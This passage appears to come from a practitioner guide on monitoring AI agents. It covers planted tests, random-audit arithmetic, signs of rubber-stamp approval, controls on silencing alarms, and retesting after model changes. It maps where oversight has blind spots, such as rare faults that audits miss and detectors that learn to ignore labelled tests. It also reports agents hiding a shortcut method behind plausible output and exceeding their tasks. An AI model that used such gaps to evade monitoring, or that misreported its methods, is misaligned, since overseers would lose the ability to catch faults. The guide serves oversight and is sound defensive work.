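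The planted action should carry no label that the detector can read, because it may learn to ignore anything marked as a test. The team can keep the list of tests elsewhere and reveal whether a page was a test only after the overseer has responded. Overseers who know or can guess beforehand which pages are tests may dismiss a real one.

### Random audits of quiet runs

Planted tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of. To look for others, reviewers can read randomly chosen runs that raised no alarm. If a share p of quiet runs contains a fault, the chance that n randomly chosen runs are all free of faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 runs, that chance falls to 5 percent when:

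(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = about 1%

If the true fault rate were above 1 percent, the team would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no faults in 300 audits. The team can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of audits gives a quick approximation of this limit. The last column applies the limit to all 500 runs, since nearly all of them should be quiet.

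| Audits with no fault found | Fault rate could still be | Faulty runs a night at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 48 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 15 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

Even if reviewers audit 300 runs and find no faults, as many as five runs a night could still be faulty, or 150 a month. If they find one fault among the 300, the upper limit on the fault rate rises to about 1.6 percent.

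The two reviewers have 360 minutes a day for the review queue, enough for 72 five-minute audits if they read nothing else. That would leave 428 of the night's 500 runs unread, and if one run were faulty, they would miss it 86 percent of the time. If audits take a third of the reviewers' time, they can do 24 a day and need two and a half weeks to reach 300. At that rate, they would miss a single faulty run 95 percent of the time.

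Repeated faults are easier to find. At 24 audits a day, a fault that affects 1 percent of runs would appear in the audited runs about once every four working days, and one that affects 1 run in 1,000 would appear about once every two months. The team should restart the count after changing the model or the prompts, because the earlier audits covered a different system.

Random audits would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 would have had a 1.3 percent chance of including any of them, and reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. To find rare but serious faults, the team has to search every transcript with software, as Anthropic did. It can use random audits to estimate how often more common faults occur.

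### What a five-minute audit can miss

The arithmetic holds only if reviewers recognize every fault in the runs they read. If they recognize only half, 300 clean audits show that the rate is below about 2 percent, rather than 1 percent. The corrected limit is the limit in the table divided by the share of faults that an audit catches. That share may be low, because people tend to miss rare targets.

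*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well agents could do ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers in the allowed range.

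The researchers discovered only by examining the steps that the agent had used one fly's data to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so an audit that checked only the output would have passed this run. The same method could have given a badly wrong answer with another fly.

The laboratory's lead researcher described another error that is hard to see. Some programming languages number the first item in a list as zero and others as one, so an agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one video frame. Each label then describes the wrong moment, but the code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

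People can't realistically read everything that agents write. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 250 words a minute takes about 29 minutes. Passi and Singh don't consider an agent's own explanation of its steps a reliable substitute, because it can be incomplete or wrong.

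The lead researcher used a quicker check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their movements should rise and fall in opposite phase on a graph. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds, but it needs somebody who knows how flies walk, and the graph can still look right when the labels are one frame off.

This fieldwork shows that an acceptable result can hide a bad method, but not how often that happens. The team was looking for such faults in tasks designed for the purpose. Reviewers with two hours to check 24 runs would probably find fewer.

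The evidence reviewers need is often in the transcript. Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs in full, and in 72 percent of them something in the record contradicted the agent's mistake before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. The median mistake came 18 percent of the way through the run. These figures depend on Claude's judgment and cover only runs known to have failed, but they suggest that a reviewer with five minutes should look at the agent's early decisions and at any results that contradict its final answer.

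For each kind of job, the team can also write down one check that would fail if the method were wrong. For the weekly sales report, a reviewer could compare the number of customers included with the number in the database. Reviewers should read one run a day closely, for 30 minutes, in place of six quick audits. If the close readings turn up faults that the quick audits missed, the team should change how it does quick audits and widen its estimate of how many faulty runs have gone undetected.

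## Measuring and auditing the alarm system

The hypothetical team can use random audits and planted tests to estimate what its alarms miss. It also needs to know how its people cope with the alarms they get. A one-page monthly report can cover both.

### Eight measures for a monthly report

| Measure | Starting target | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per night | At most 2, and 0.7 or fewer on average | Google's practice for the ceiling, judgment for the average |
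| Pages that needed action at night | At least 80% | Judgment |
| Time to acknowledge, and to stop the harm | Nine in ten within 20 minutes and 50 minutes | Judgment, from the team's planning figures |
| Share from the ten most frequent sources | 5% or less in a plant; under 20% of the team's review queue | ISA and IEC for 5%, judgment for 20% |
| Alarms open for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 on any day | ISA and IEC; EEMUA allows up to 10 |
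| Time in flood | Under 1% | ISA and IEC |
| Test alarms caught | Every test page and 95% of planted faults | Judgment |
| Faults found only by audit | None serious, and at most 1 in 100 audited runs | Judgment |

Even the targets from standards are based largely on committee members' experience, and some need adjusting for agents. The 5 percent target suits a plant with thousands of possible alarm sources. Ten agents that each sent one page in a month with 60 pages would account for 17 percent of the total. The team therefore applies this measure to the review queue, which gets hundreds of items, and lists the sources of its pages instead. The 20 percent figure is the usual action limit in VanCamp's article.

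Alarms open for more than a day are hard to count from a log, according to VanCamp, because an alarm may start before the month begins or end after the month is over. Counting them from the list of open alarms every morning avoids the problem. If the reviewers have weekends off, they should measure how long alarms stay open in working days, or every alarm from Friday night will look neglected on Monday. The report should show the highest ten-minute alarm count beside the flood figure.

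Response times are worth recording, even though the standards set no targets for them. Guy measured how long a plant's alarms took to return to normal and estimated that targeted suppression could cut the alarm rate by 30 percent. An alarm that regularly clears before anyone acts probably doesn't need a person to respond.

A team can meet the audit target by auditing fewer runs, because it will then find fewer faults. The report should therefore also give the number of audits, which is about 400 a month if the reviewers do 18 quick audits and one close reading each working day.

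### A month with 140 pages

Suppose the team's overseer received 140 pages in a 30-night month, against a budget of 60. At 30 minutes each, the pages took 70 hours, and three agents sent half of them.

The team first checks the count. VanCamp lists faulty calculation as a common cause of a high alarm rate. For example, a report may include logged alarms that never reached the operator. Here, the paging company's records confirm all 140 pages. The team then reads each page and sorts it by cause.

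| Source | Pages | Needed a person at night | Cause | Change | Expected next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-import agent | 30 | 0 | It uses a new key that nobody added to its task record | Confirm the key with its owner and update the record | 0 |
| Cluster-cleanup agent | 24 | 1 | The software allows 10 seconds for a hold to take effect, but this agent's jobs need up to 40 | Wait 60 seconds before paging | 3 |
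| Customer-update agent | 16 | 16 | It times out halfway through changes to a live database | Put each change in a transaction | 2 |
| Six shared outages | 34 | 4 | The grouping rule missed time-outs | Group them, and page only if work is due before morning | 4 |
| Events with a confirmed hold | 22 | 0 | The priority stayed high after the hold worked | Lower the priority once software confirms the hold | 0 |
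| Everything else | 14 | 14 | Separate, real problems | None | 14 |
| Total | 140 | 35 | | | 23 |

Only a quarter of the pages needed someone to respond at night. The data-import agent did the most harm. It sent a false credential alarm every night, which taught the overseer to dismiss the one event that always triggers a page.

Silencing the three noisiest agents would have hidden 17 real problems. All 16 pages from the customer-update agent were correct, and the agent itself needed repair. The team can use a list of frequent sources to decide where to look first, but somebody has to read the alarms before deciding what to change.

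Fixing the three agents would still leave 75 pages, which is over budget. All five changes together should reduce the total to 23, of which 21 would need action. Those 23 pages come to 0.77 a night, slightly above the team's limit for the average. The changes would also move about 40 items a month into the review queue, or roughly two per working day.

Before adopting the new rules, the team can replay the month's events through them to estimate how many pages they would produce. Even if the estimate is right, next month's count could fall anywhere from about 14 to 33 by chance. A lower count could also mean that a detector has stopped working, so the team should call the changes a success only if the system still catches the same share of planted faults.

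### When review becomes a formality

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the approval log to judge whether reviewers examine what they approve, which page counts do not show. The paper is a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. If a bank's settings require a person to approve every important action but the log shows that reviewers accept actions reflexively, the draft would classify the agent as one that works without such approval.

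An approval rate near 100 percent is the most familiar warning sign, but it doesn't always mean reviewers are careless. If automatic checks have left only one bad request in 1,000, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean reviewers are catching the bad requests, either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved between 40 and 67 percent of the prompts in which an agent was exceeding its task. The rate was highest among people who had written their own permission policies, but those policies determined which actions they saw, so the result doesn't show that writing a policy made anyone careless.

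Another sign is a decision made faster than anyone could read the item. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word request takes two minutes to read, so nobody can read it in full and approve it within ten seconds. But the reviewer may have read the plan earlier that day, or may be closing the fifth alert about the same problem. Long times are ambiguous too, because the reviewer may have opened the item and then left it.

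Muted channels are the third sign. A person may have muted a channel because it is too noisy, because they are off duty, or because they get the same alarms through another app. The team can compare the list of muted channels with the rota and send a test alarm to anyone who should be reachable.

Planted requests can resolve much of the doubt about whether reviewers catch bad proposals. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally giving reviewers a harmless but clearly wrong proposal and blocking the action before it takes effect. One each working day gives the team about 20 results a month. Twenty results are enough to expose a reviewer who approves everything, but too few to measure a catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 could have a true catch rate from 68 to 99 percent.

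If reviewers miss many items, the problem may be the items rather than the reviewers. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing an agent's information because of time pressure, fatigue or the amount of it. The study recommends showing people the important actions, anything unexpected and the resources the agent used. The team should try presenting items this way before reprimanding anyone.

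### Who may change an alarm

People tired of an alarm will look for a way to silence it, so the team needs rules for silencing alarms safely. Muting silences a phone or channel. Shelving hides one alarm for a limited time, then brings it back automatically. Retuning changes an alarm's threshold, delay or priority.

| Change | Who may make it | How long it lasts | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute a phone or channel | Anyone who is not on call | Until their next shift | Somebody else receives the pages |
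| Shelve a medium- or low-priority alarm | The overseer or a reviewer | Until the next handover | It goes on the handover list |
| Shelve a high-priority alarm | Two people together | One hour | The affected runs stay on hold |
| Retune an alarm | One person proposes it and another approves it, by day | Until the next yearly check or model change | They have replayed past events with the new setting |
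| Delete an alarm | The group that rationalizes alarms | Permanently | They record why nobody needs it |

These rules are judgment calls, and a larger team might want stricter ones. Overseers retune alarms only during the day because at 3 a.m. they mainly want the noise to stop, and a threshold set in haste can stay in place for years. No agent should have permission to make any of these changes.

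US pipeline companies must keep similar controls. Under eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*, the federal rule for hazardous liquid pipelines, each company must at least once a month identify inhibited alarms and false alarms that affect safety. Inspectors from PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, use its *Control Room Management, Inspection Form* (2012), which calls for records of when staff disabled each point, when they restored it and how long it was out. Controllers may adjust some operational limits but should not be able to change critical safety limits.

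The agent team's record should also include the name of the person who changed a setting, the reason, and the old and new settings. Software can compare the live settings with the approved list every day, as some plant control systems do. Guy reports that ISA-18.2 sets a target of zero unauthorized changes, which also suits agents. EEMUA's target of fewer than 30 shelved alarms doesn't suit them, because a team with 40 alarm rules could shelve nearly three-quarters of them and still meet it.

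VanCamp warns that hiding a long-standing alarm lowers the count of open alarms without fixing anything. The monthly report should therefore show hidden alarms next to open ones.

### Why a new model needs new tests

A threshold fits the behavior of the model in use when the team set it. The earlier job averaged 200 tool calls and had limits at 140 and 260. If a new model does the same work in 130 calls, every healthy run will trigger the lower limit, while a run that goes wrong and makes 230 calls will trigger neither limit.

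After the detector's model is replaced, a score of 0.8 may not represent the same risk as before. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.4 to 0.8 percent, the team would get 400 more false flags a night at the same threshold. An upgrade can also miss attacks that the old version caught, as Anthropic found when it strengthened its classifier.

Hsu and colleagues would normally void earlier test results after any change to the model, or to the software around it, that could alter the behavior tested. They would do the same after several other changes, including the addition of more consequential kinds of action and the removal of a critical control. The pipeline rule similarly requires companies to check safety-related alarm limits whenever they calibrate or change the associated instrument, and at least once every calendar year.

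Before switching detectors, the hypothetical team should test the new version on its labelled past events and planted faults. Before switching agent models, it can move 25 of the 500 runs to the new model, watch them for a week and set new limits based on their behaviour. Some providers update models without much notice, so every run should record its model version, and a change in version should automatically start the tests.

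### What the Toledo refinery changed

After the 2022 fire, CSB recommended that the Toledo refinery stop relying on a single measure averaged over a month. The new owner measured alarm floods both daily and monthly, and rewrote its alarm philosophy to include EEMUA's guidance on alarm rates after an upset.

A tracker records each time a console exceeds its ten-minute limit, and the process control team reviews and closes each entry. CSB published no alarm counts from before and after the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

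The agent team can open a similar line for every night with more than two pages. In the invented month, doing so would probably have led somebody to find the data-import agent's missing record within the first week, which would have prevented more than 20 pages.

### Asking the people who answer alarms

Logs do not show whether an alarm made sense to the person who received it. The fourth edition of EEMUA's guide includes two questionnaires for finding this out. In the operator questionnaire, people give their impression of the alarm system as a whole. Guy points out that a system can look poor on the usual measures and still do well on this questionnaire. Operators may have learned to work around its faults, or the measures may miss something operators value. The answers therefore need checking against the logs.

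In the usefulness questionnaire, the operator puts each individual alarm into one of five categories: action, check, noted, little use or nuisance. Atkinson's operators used this form when they rated identical alarms, and they agreed poorly. Their agreement score was less than a third of the 0.67 that researchers usually want as a minimum even for tentative conclusions.

Atkinson suggests several reasons for the disagreement. The categories overlap, since anyone who acts on an alarm has also checked and noted it. The operators had no training in the form and filled it in while running a simulated plant. Some of the alarms may also have been ambiguous, in which case the disagreement is useful information about them. Atkinson did not test the operator questionnaire, so its reliability is unknown.

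For agents, asking the responder a few factual questions after each page would probably work better than asking for a usefulness score. The questions could include what they did, whether it could have waited until morning, and what they had to look up. Another good question, from the Energy Institute's checklist, is whether the alarm exists to make a person do something that software should have done. Two people can answer the questions separately for the same 20 pages, and the team can rewrite the alarms they disagree on.

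### Questions for an outside auditor

An auditor needs to compare the written rules with what people do. On PHMSA's form, inspectors mark a company's procedures and their implementation separately, and note whether they relied on observation, records or interviews. Hsu and colleagues similarly separate a company's description of an agent, tests run by the company, and the same tests run by an independent assessor. Even an independent assessor needs the company's approval logs, because no laboratory test can show how the company's reviewers behave in everyday work.

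| Question | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does each alarm have a reason, a response and a time limit? | Rationalization records for ten pages from the past month |
| Which alarms were muted or shelved, by whom and for how long? | The change log, and the list of alarms hidden today |
| Do the live thresholds match the approved ones? | Settings exported from the running system during the audit |
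| Has the team tested its thresholds since the last model change? | Model versions by run, with dated test results |
| Do reviewers notice bad requests? | Decision times, edits, rejections and results of planted requests |
| Do people have enough time? | Pages per person, minutes per review item and unread items |
| Who answers if the overseer does not, and can they stop the agents? | The rota, paging records and results of drills |
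| What did the alarms miss? | Audited runs, how the team chose them, and the faults it found |
| Did the team fix what the last audit found? | A list of faults with dates found, actions and dates closed |

The live settings matter because a list of approved thresholds can be out of date. For the same reason, PHMSA tells inspectors in its form to look for checks of the values in the running system.

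The auditor, not the team, should choose which nights and alarms to examine, and should also ask to watch one full test, in which someone plants a harmless fault and times how long the overseer's phone takes to ring.
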